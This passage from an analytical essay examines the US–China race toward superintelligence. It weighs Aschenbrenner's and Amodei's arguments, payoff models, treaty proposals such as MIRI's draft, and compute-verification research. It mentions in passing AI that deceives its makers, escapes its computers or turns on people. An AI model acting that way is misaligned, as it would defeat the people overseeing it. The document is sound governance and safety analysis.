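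| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams are more reckless when there is more enmity between them, and generally when there are more of them, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer together. Surprisingly, knowing where they stand also makes teams more reckless. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind, while a team that doesn't know its position has less to gain from gambling. This is a problem for the plan to use a healthy lead to buy time for safety, because a government has to know how far ahead it is before it can decide how long to pause,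 and it may find that the gap is small.

In this model, a large lead does make the winner safe, because the leader takes every precaution once the lead is as big as the enmity. But a campaign to outrun China makes the leader more careful only if the lead grows faster than the enmity. If both double, the leader is no more careful than before. Safety advocates who object to race framing can therefore accept the model and still think that Aschenbrenner's rhetoric undermines his plan.

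Armstrong and colleagues also assign skill at random, so no team in their model gets its initial lead by cutting corners. The model therefore shows why a lead is good to have, but not that racing for one is worth the risk. It also ends when the first team builds its AI, whereas in reality the teams behind would carry on. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the players who took chances were the ones who had fallen behind.

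### Speeding up or slowing China down

How much time a lead gives a country depends on how the country got it. Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence in 36 months and China in 43. If American companies cut their time to 24 months, the lead grows from seven months to 19. They can then pause for a year, but they would then reach superintelligence in month 36, the same as if they hadn't sped up. China may also have sped up in response, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a crucial objection in *Against racing to AGI*.

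Now suppose export controls delay China from month 43 to month 60, while the Americans keep to their original pace. The Americans then have a 24-month lead, and all of it is extra time.

Hurrying first could still make sense if time for safety research is more useful later. Researchers who pause near the end can study the dangerous systems directly and use more capable AI to help, so a year of alignment research then might be worth several years of it now. This is probably the best reason for a safety-minded person to favour speed, but it depends on developers recognising the right moment to stop and then stopping.

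Most of what Anthropic recommends would slow China down. It wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres, and punish those that copy American models. It cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Selling China advanced chips openly would cut that to about twice as much.

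The post equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. The gap between American and Chinese models has been much smaller, so chips alone don't guarantee the lead Aschenbrenner wanted. Chip controls also push China to make its own chips, but they can lengthen a lead without requiring American companies to be less careful.

### The nearest rival is American

A lead over China doesn't give an American company time for safety work if its closest competitor is also American. Amodei wrote in 2025 that several companies in the United States would have the millions of chips needed. Even in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, a small group of American laboratories shares the frontier. If one of them paused for six months, the others could pass it, even if China were far behind.

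In Gan's model, a single company can do little to reduce the risk. When one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two only cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk drops from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would bring. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each race, slow down or stop. The firms are more likely to slow down together when the danger is greater or safety research progresses faster. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

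Aschenbrenner saw this problem, which is one reason he expected the government to bring the laboratories into a single project. Such a project would solve the problem, but none existed by late 2026. That September, five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, puts no limit on speed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

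Some companies had begun to talk about slowing down together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published comparable data, but warned that the main measure Pachocki suggested has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. That measure captures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training and leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

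According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and his second essay on the subject proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. But researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks at his company, Anthropic, and found that its models were improving at well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升* (Wu, 2026), published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that METR mainly credited Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

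This may look hypocritical, but Gan's model predicts that a worried company will behave this way when its rivals haven't agreed to anything. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would expect its figures, including how much of its research is done by AI, to change if laboratories coordinated.

### Would a frightened country slow down?

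Suppose the American government controlled all the leading laboratories and had a two-year lead. Futerman's objection, described earlier, is that it would have built that lead by persuading the country that losing to China would mean ruin. If its leaders then paused for safety, they would have to explain why they were letting China catch up. They would also be uncertain how large the lead was, and if no disaster happened, nobody could be sure that the pause had prevented one.

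The debate over American safety laws suggests how hard this would be. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the laws under discussion in 2025, together with the next round activists wanted, would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. That would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the laws would shorten the lead by less than a week. Opponents still argued that such rules would help China win, and some of the loudest, including David Sacks at the White House, also opposed strict limits on selling chips to China.

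People who object to losing a week seem unlikely to give up six months. But they may have objected because they thought the laws pointless, and they might feel differently if researchers caught a powerful AI deceiving its makers. Aschenbrenner is thinking of that sort of moment when he writes about slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A long lead would at least make the decision easier, since a president whose country is two years ahead risks much less by pausing than one whose country is two months ahead.

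### Stolen models

Theft could wipe out a lead of any length, as Aschenbrenner himself warned. A six-month pause would normally cut a 24-month lead to 18 months, but if Chinese spies copied the best American model on the last day of the pause, no lead would remain. A pause would also give spies more time to steal a model. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Mateusz quotes, China is about six months behind until it steals an American model in early 2027.

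Companies can lose part of a lead without being hacked. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as The Decoder reported. A developer could prevent this during a pause by keeping its newest model private, though it would give up revenue.

Both camps have reason to want better security. Astral Codex Ten notes that the measures that keep spies out of a data centre also help contain a dangerous AI. California's safety law SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models.

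### "Then what?"

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern assumes for the sake of argument that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China, and asks what it would do next. In this scenario, China's leaders would see that AGI was possible, declare a national emergency and start a crash programme. While it was ahead, the United States could hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, buy China off by sharing the technology, or enjoy rapid economic growth until China caught up. Gwern challenges supporters of a race to say which option they would choose and why a real government would go through with it, and suspects that governments would settle for an easier stopgap. Gwern adds that asking the AGI for a plan would not help if the government had already rejected every workable one.

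Alignment research is a better answer than any of these, because a government can spend the year making its own AI safe without attacking anyone. But it meets Gwern's objection only for that year. When Chinese developers catch up, they will need to control their AI too, and if they can't, the lead will only have delayed the catastrophe. To prevent that, the United States would have to share its safety methods, stop China from building superintelligence, or rely on its own AI to contain one that escaped. A government afraid of losing its lead might reject even sharing, which sounds easiest, because a method for making AI do what people want could also make Chinese AI more useful.

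Aschenbrenner's answer is the bargain described earlier, in which China accepts safety rules because it knows it has lost. The United States must therefore still be far ahead when it makes the offer, and must get there without provoking the preventive attack that he and others fear. With a 24-month lead, it could pause for six months and perhaps still be far enough ahead to bargain. If its lead were only seven months, the same pause would leave it one month ahead, seeking an agreement with a China that had good reason to think it could still win.

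## Could the United States and China agree to hold back?

Aschenbrenner would offer China an agreement only once the United States had nearly won, because he expects any earlier one to collapse. In January 2026, Amodei gave his own reasons for doubting that the two countries could agree to stop. Safety advocates answer that an agreement could hold if each side could monitor the other, and several have outlined possible agreements.

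### Why Aschenbrenner expects cheating

Aschenbrenner's main worry is breakout: if the world had no nuclear weapons, a country that cheated, or a third country, could dominate everyone else by building a few. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, he considers arms control just as fragile when technology is changing fast. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be fragile for both reasons.

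His view has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for about two decades. Safety advocates who cite the convention as proof that rivals can cooperate need to account for this violation.

But cheating takes time, and negotiators can try to make it take longer. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran didn't make an Iranian bomb impossible. It aimed to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one from two or three months to a year, so that other governments could respond. An AI agreement would have to pass a similar test:

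time to detect cheating + time to respond < time the cheat needs to win

No inspectors would be fast enough if a new superintelligence could disarm a great power within weeks, but even slow ones could be useful if turning it into working weapons took two years, as Ding's history of slow adoption suggests it might.

### How good would the inspectors have to be?

The payoff example from earlier gives a rough answer. Both sides have agreed to hold back, which is worth 0 to each, and one is thinking of cheating. If nobody notices, it races alone and scores 10 − 110*p* on average, where *p* is the risk of losing control. If inspectors catch it early, its rival starts racing too, and the average score is −100*p*. Let *q* be the chance of going unnoticed. Cheating pays only if

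*q* > 10*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

| Risk of losing control | Chance of going unnoticed that makes cheating pay | Share of cheats inspectors must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | more than 10% | 90% |
| 2% | more than 20% | 80% |
| 5% | more than 53% | 47% |
| 10% | cheating never pays | none |

Inspections matter most as a deterrent when governments think AI is fairly safe. At a 20% risk, where the game is a trust dilemma, a state would lose by cheating even if it were certain it would not be caught. It would still want inspections to check that its rival was holding back, because it would be better off racing if it thought its rival was more than 60% likely to race.

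A government that sees no risk at all has nothing to lose by cheating, since the worst outcome in this example is a return to the race. Deterring it would take some further punishment. The more confident of the two governments therefore limits how strong an agreement can be, which is a serious problem if one leader listens to the optimists.

Safety advocates make three points in reply to Aschenbrenner. Neither country has superintelligence yet, so neither has to give it up. Each fears the other's victory, so both would gain from a deal that prevents it. And the largest computing sites are hard to hide, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The first point makes an agreement easier to sign but not to keep, since a world without superintelligence is the case Aschenbrenner considers unstable. Their case therefore depends mostly on whether each country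 can monitor the other's computers.

### Amodei's case for denying chips instead

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the companion to "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei compares powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and discusses five kinds of danger, from AI with hostile aims of its own to mass unemployment. The title comes from Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei considers the risk of AI turning on people real and hard to fix, but not inevitable.

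Near the end he calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others soon will. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He can't see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given the technology's value and the lack of any means to enforce a deal.

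Amodei would instead deny those countries chips and the machines that make them. This might delay them by a few years, until they could make their own. Democracies could use the delay to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. Common laws would restrain the race between their own companies. In 2024 Amodei wanted a lead in order to protect democracy, but by 2026 he had adopted something very like Aschenbrenner's idea of a healthy lead.

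In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long reply, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the export controls but thinks that describing the situation so adversarially is unlikely to end well. He complains that Amodei foresees a possible catastrophe but offers "a slight moderation" and doesn't even discuss preparing the means to slow down in case they are needed. He suspects that Amodei feels unable to raise the idea in public.

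Mowshowitz also quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as though AI might be extremely hard to make safe unless it had enough evidence to the contrary. Amodei now wants stronger evidence of danger before anyone takes drastic action. His reason is that rules without good evidence provoke a backlash, but this is still a real change from Anthropic's 2023 position.

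Amodei shows that democracies would gain little by stopping alone, but most people who want a pause want a mutual one, so this part of his argument doesn't answer them. The campaign group PauseAI, which Astral Codex Ten calls the most extreme organisation of this kind, asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign.

His point about enforcement is much stronger. Yet he also writes that export controls "appear to mostly just work". If American officials can track chips well enough to deny them to China, they have a good start on counting them for a treaty. Smuggling would be a minor problem for both policies. But over time, export controls would make a treaty harder to enforce if they led China to make all its own chips, because foreigners couldn't easily count that supply.

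"Machines of Loving Grace" wouldn't help negotiators either. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he considers the idea that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Chinese leaders who read this might doubt that an agreement would stop democracies from trying to undermine their government.

Dario Amodei's position continued to change in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous AI, and by September he was calling for a slowdown. The US government would need some such power over American companies to keep its side of any agreement with China.

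### What happened in 1946

Governments have tried once before to control a decisive weapon early in its history. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its UN representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards. Inspectors would be able to go where they needed to, and no great power would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

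The Soviet Union instead wanted countries to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before settling the controls, and it wanted to keep the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet support, the plan went no further. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

Aschenbrenner could take this as a warning about any early treaty. Everyone knew what the bomb could do, but the two governments still didn't trust each other enough to agree on who should go first. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and didn't want foreign inspectors in his country.

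But the Americans and Soviets quarrelled over who should go first because the Americans already had the bomb. Baruch asked the Soviets to open their mines and give up their own programme, while the Americans would keep their bombs for the time being and the knowledge of how to make them for good. The United States and China could agree on superintelligence before either has a monopoly on it. However, America has far more computing power, so Beijing might see a freeze much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to preserve an American advantage.

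The Baruch Plan's failure is at least as much a problem for Aschenbrenner's own plan. He wants the leading country to offer generous terms from a position of strength. Baruch did roughly that, and the Soviet Union refused and caught up in three years. Aschenbrenner can reply that the American lead was too small. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and Stalin had no reason to think he had lost. If the United States had superintelligence, China might have no hope of catching up. But the United States would first have to get that far ahead, before China attacked or caught up.

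Aschenbrenner prefers a later precedent, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and says American military power made it work. That explanation leaves out the Soviet Union, which drafted the 1968 non-proliferation treaty with the United States when each could destroy the other. Rivals of similar strength can evidently cooperate to keep a weapon from others. But the treaty let both keep their arsenals, so it is a poor precedent for an agreement that neither will build the weapon at all.

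The Baruch Plan is evidence for Aschenbrenner's view that trust is hard to win, but also for his critics' view that countries should negotiate early, because the best time to negotiate was before anyone had the bomb.

### Four alternatives to the race

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines in *The Hopium Wars* as controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals. He also points to A Narrow Path, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third option, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The strictest proposal is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,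 2025).

| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Any AI whose maker can't show that people can control it | Each country's own regulator | America keeps its standards anyway, out of self-interest |
| A Narrow Path | Superintelligence for 20 years, and AI that improves AI | National licensing bodies, then an international commission | Countries that adopt the bans hold back without it |
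| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training above a set amount of computing, if auditors find the risk unacceptable | A network of national AI safety institutes | The institutes can pause only the members' projects |
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | The plan fails, because it needs both powers to lead it |

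Tegmark wants countries to treat AI as they treat medicines and aircraft. A company would have to show, with numbers, that its product was safe enough to sell, and for the most dangerous systems it would have to do this before developing them. AGI would remain unapproved until someone worked out how to control it, while everything that met the standards could go "full steam ahead". Once the United States and China each had such rules, they would have reason to harmonise them and to press other countries to follow. Tegmark thinks both would end up far richer than if either had conquered the world, and that AGI is worth waiting another couple of decades for.

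Tegmark's readers objected that his definition of "tool" AI assumes what he needs to prove. It is easy to show that people can control AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but much harder to show this for a general assistant that manages someone's daily affairs, the kind of AI people most want to buy. Another reader pointed out that "tool" suggests something that does nothing unless asked, whereas Tegmark's definition would cover an AI agent acting independently as long as someone could control it.

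Tegmark answered that the burden would fall on companies, and a product without a convincing guarantee would stay off the market. This keeps the definition workable, but regulators who took the standard literally might have to ban many of the general models that people already use. One commenter asked where o1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, would fit, since nobody knew how to give a confident numerical guarantee for it.

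His plan also offers little protection against cheating. A government could hold its companies to strict standards while its army built AGI in secret, and a national regulator would be neither able nor willing to tell the other side.

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, adds an international system to the national rules. It would prohibit AI that can improve other AI or escape from its computers, and would license large training runs. But China might sign and then enforce the rules badly. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique, argues that Chinese regulators lack the independence the plan assumes. In 2020 China's securities regulator blocked the financial company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, after its founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities. Chinese enforcement of AI rules comes in campaigns and is "selective and uneven".

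The critique proposes relying less on independent regulators and more on technical competence and outside checks, as China's civil nuclear industry does. That seems right for both countries, because an inspector who can see what a data centre is doing needs to trust the local regulator less.

Scholefield and colleagues would let companies continue under supervision. For projects above a set amount of computing, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and the safety institutes could stop the project if they judged the danger unacceptable. Governments may find it easier to promise to stop under certain conditions than to stop today. But they would have to keep the promise just when the AI had become most valuable, and the auditors would have to recognise the danger in time.

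### How MIRI's draft would work

Scher and colleagues don't want to wait for that moment. They would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban is strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models during the halt, which might last for decades.

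A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Its members would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. They would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside monitored sites.

Some arithmetic shows why the number is so low. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A thousand, costing around $31 million, would need a month. Inspectors could therefore safely miss a few chips, but not a warehouse full of them. Larger runs would be much harder to do in secret, since one a hundred times larger would take those thousand chips eight years.

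Better algorithms would gradually undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations at the start would take 10²² after a little over four years, and nobody would need approval for it. One of Tegmark's commenters expected dangerous AI to come within reach of home computers in about ten years, and thought governments would then have to confiscate the computers or give up.

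The draft therefore bans research into more powerful general AI as well. Scher and colleagues say such a ban would normally be a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. That might slow progress a great deal, but monitoring researchers is far more intrusive than counting chips, and a few gifted people are easier to hide than a data centre.

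They also address the breakout problem. A country with monitored chips could expel the inspectors and start training at once. If the members dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they accept that this shortens the warning. So the instability Aschenbrenner describes is partly a matter of choice, because the two governments could get more time by destroying a large share of their chips, if they were willing to lose them.

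The sanctions are less convincing. Members would use export controls and economic pressure against countries outside the agreement, and then disrupt dangerous projects if they had to. These measures might work on a small state that the United States and China both opposed, but if either country used them against the other, the danger of preventive war would return.

Scher and colleagues admit that the draft would give up America's technological lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and could help authoritarian governments. They also concede that nobody yet has the political will to adopt it, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding limits in stages.

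### What could inspectors check in 2026?

Inspectors would need to find the chips, learn what they were being used for, and detect forbidden research. Researchers published work on all three tasks in 2026, but they were still designing and assessing their methods, which were not yet ready for governments to use.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to find and control AI chips, including tracking, inspections and export controls. It considers only whether these are technically feasible, not whether a government would let foreign inspectors in, the issue that prevented inspections in 1946. It also leaves out the consumer graphics cards in gaming computers.

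*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap the network cables of a computing cluster that a country has declared. It would record the traffic so that both sides could later check whether the cluster had done what its owner claimed. The difficulty is that neither side will trust equipment that the other could have tampered with. The design is schematic, and it can't reveal undeclared clusters.

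*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check compliance with limits on research itself. The paper acknowledges that it could also serve as a guide for people who want to evade the checks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the most pessimistic assessment. The treaty proposals it reviews, including Scholefield's, depend on technical mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". These include meters built into chips, cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules, and ways to check compliance without exposing secrets.

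This largely supports Amodei's complaint about enforcement, at least for agreements that rely on automatic checks. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving human inspectors continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed a less intrusive method. Intelligence agencies could use sales records and electricity use to look for hidden sites. An agreement signed in late 2026 could probably have covered the largest known data centres this way, though with a significant loss of secrecy. Nobody had shown that inspectors could reliably find a thousand hidden chips.

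### When would Tegmark join the race?

One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* asked Tegmark what would make him switch to the entente strategy. If there were compelling evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as fast as possible and had worse safety plans than the Americans, the commenter saw only two choices: trying to reach AGI first or hoping that China would change course.

Tegmark replied, as he usually does, that self-interest would hold both governments back. That explains why he thinks the situation won't arise, but not what he would do if it did. In the payoff example, racing against a determined rival can be the lesser evil, so someone who rejects the race in every circumstance has to believe that the risk of losing control is very high, or that a second racer adds a lot to it.

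The commenter also noted that many people have a motive to declare cooperation impossible before anyone has tried it, and wanted the United States to make a good-faith effort first. The two governments have already held talks, and the United States could go further by offering to exchange inspectors at a few large data centres, which would fit the early stages of MIRI's plan. If China refused, that would be better evidence for Aschenbrenner's view than any he had in 2024. Acceptance would be weaker evidence against it, since a country that is behind has good reason to keep the leader talking.

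## Did the essays push American policy toward a race?

In November 2024, five months after "Situational Awareness" came out, a commission that advises Congress called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration declared a race for global dominance in AI, and that November it compared its AI programme for science to the Manhattan Project. These events looked like proof to safety advocates who had feared that talk of a race would be self-fulfilling.

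A policy can follow an essay without resulting from it. The link counts as *cited* if the people behind a policy or proposal name the essay, and *plausible* if the timing and content fit but they don't mention it. If something else explains the policy better, the policy is *merely later in time*.

### Who read them?

"Situational Awareness" reached powerful people. Goldman (2025), who profiled Aschenbrenner for the magazine Fortune, reports that Ivanka Trump praised it on social media and that policymakers and national security officials passed it around. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Goldman he had sensed that some general would read it and decide to act. Goldman thinks Aschenbrenner was aiming for something like the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" of 1946, which alerted Washington to the Soviet threat. But she doesn't name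 any official who changed a policy because of the essay.

The clearest citation is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a proposal for protecting a national AI project from Chinese spies and saboteurs. It credits Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" with bringing the idea of such a project into the mainstream, though people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. The work behind the proposal took 12 months, so it probably began around the time the essay appeared. The link to the essay is explicitly cited, but the document is a proposal, not a government decision.

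The influence of Amodei's essay is harder to trace. In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman cited it, Aschenbrenner's essay and a newspaper article by OpenAI's Sam Altman as examples of a view that was gaining influence in American politics. They thought this view had not yet shaped military or industrial policy much. Most American politicians still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

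### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to monitor China and how presidents dealt with it. The commission can only make recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under this proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give their supplies a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of almost all of a supplier's other orders. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

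Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, says he proposed the idea to his colleagues. He explained to Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He didn't mention either essay. Asked about the danger of losing control, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government.

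Kuiken's project also differed from Aschenbrenner's. He had in mind contracts with industry rather than merged laboratories at a secure site, and the Commission's recommendation leaves out the pause for safety. Aaronson had worried about this kind of use, telling Goldman that even if Aschenbrenner didn't believe in accelerating at all costs, people who did would use his essay.

"Situational Awareness" plausibly influenced the Commission. The essay had made a Manhattan Project for AGI a topic of conversation in Washington just before the Commission proposed one. But the Commission was already studying the subject four months before the essay appeared, when it held the hearing recorded in the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) on 1 February. Altman had also used the phrase "AGI Manhattan Project" with intelligence officials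 in 2017. "Machines of Loving Grace" can have had little influence on the proposal, since the Commission's report was "current as of October 11, 2024", the day Amodei published the essay.

### Garrison Lovely looks for the evidence

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely searched the Commission's report for evidence of this and found none. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg didn't answer Lovely's request for comment.

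Lovely also found mistakes that made him doubt whether anyone who knew the technology had read a draft. The report refers to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed and calls OpenAI a model. It also gives two conflicting definitions of AGI in one sentence, first as AI that is as good as or better than humans in every field and then as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, so Congress would have had trouble knowing when its project had succeeded.

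One reader agreed with Lovely that China probably wasn't racing yet, but thought he was criticizing errors that didn't matter. The reader also objected that Lovely had relied on China's 2017 AI plan, which reveals little about what its leaders privately wanted seven years later. Lovely answered that he had also used newer sources, and that the Commission's failure to find evidence was itself quite convincing.

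That failure is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the Commission receives secret briefings and can put what it learns in a classified annex. But Kuiken's own account supports Lovely's criticism. Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time and not to wait for American intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. Like Aschenbrenner, he was asking people to plan for a Chinese race without waiting for evidence of one.

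The Commission's own research was less alarming. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter containing the recommendation, found that China was having "mixed success" in AI and that the United States led in models, computing power and advanced chips. These findings are consistent with wanting to stay ahead, but they hardly explain the need for a wartime programme.

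### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* opens by saying that the United States is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, which is quite a different prize from Aschenbrenner's. According to Asia Times, the plan contains more than 90 policy actions and compares the contest to the space race. Winning the race to the Moon brought the United States prestige and useful technology, but it didn't leave the Soviet Union defenceless.

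President Trump's preamble comes closer to Aschenbrenner's language, describing breakthroughs that could "reshape the global balance of power" (quoted in Carvao, 2025). But people had been making such claims about AI for years, and Trump had signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI in 2019. He ordered the plan three days after returning to office in January 2025. Dean Ball, whom Statecraft names as its organising author, could draw on months of dealmaking with industry and on public comments. The only clear link between the essays and the plan is that the essays came first, although they may have made its opening sound less strange.

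The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) makes a more suggestive comparison. In this executive order of 24 November, Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the order concerns AI for scientific research and doesn't mention AGI. It told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform, which agencies would use on at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The department had 270 days to try to make the platform work for one of them.

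The order also makes most of this work "subject to available appropriations", so it didn't provide the money itself. It directs officials to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration, which would be unusual for a secret weapons project.

The order's comparison with the Manhattan Project could plausibly have come from Aschenbrenner by way of the Commission. But the Energy Department and its laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, as the order notes, so its officials hardly needed to get the comparison from an essay. The programme itself is linked to the essays only by having come after them. Its official goal, according to the Department of Energy, is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

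### Older hawks, company lobbyists and DeepSeek

American politicians were already hawkish about China before the essays appeared. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken recalls working in 2018 and 2019 on what became the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories. Congress also tightened the screening of foreign investment during those years. By 2024, according to the Commission's chapter on technology, successive administrations saw emerging technologies as central to the competition with China. A commissioner with Kuiken's background needed little persuasion that the United States should be the first to build an important technology.

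Companies were lobbying as well. Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. AI and data-centre companies would have received the contracts that the Commission proposed. According to Lovely, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned a Washington think tank about a "compute gap" a week before the Commission's report came out. The commissioners could have heard the argument for a race from many people besides Aschenbrenner, though none of this proves that they acted for the industry.

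The Commission made its proposal two months before the shock of DeepSeek's R1 model, so the shock cannot explain it. Trump's order requesting the Action Plan also came a few days before American technology stocks fell. DeepSeek probably made it easier to win support for policies that officials already wanted. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, told Axios in February 2025 that the timing was "really quite helpful" as the administration considered tighter export controls.

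These explanations overlap with the essays. Amodei runs a company that lobbies for export controls, and Aschenbrenner's investment fund gives him a possible conflict of interest. An expert on AI governance told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had mostly packaged what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories. If so, the argument would probably have reached Washington without him, though perhaps later and less persuasively. His most likely effect was to make officials take a national AGI project seriously sooner. There is much less reason to credit or blame him for America's wider rivalry with China.

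### Were safety advocates responsible for Aschenbrenner?

The Commission's recommendation upset many people in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a discussion on the movement's forum, one commenter reported having spent the day crying. The commenter thought the movement had been careless and self-aggrandising and had helped bring the proposal about, since many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay. Another commenter did not feel responsible for the proposal.

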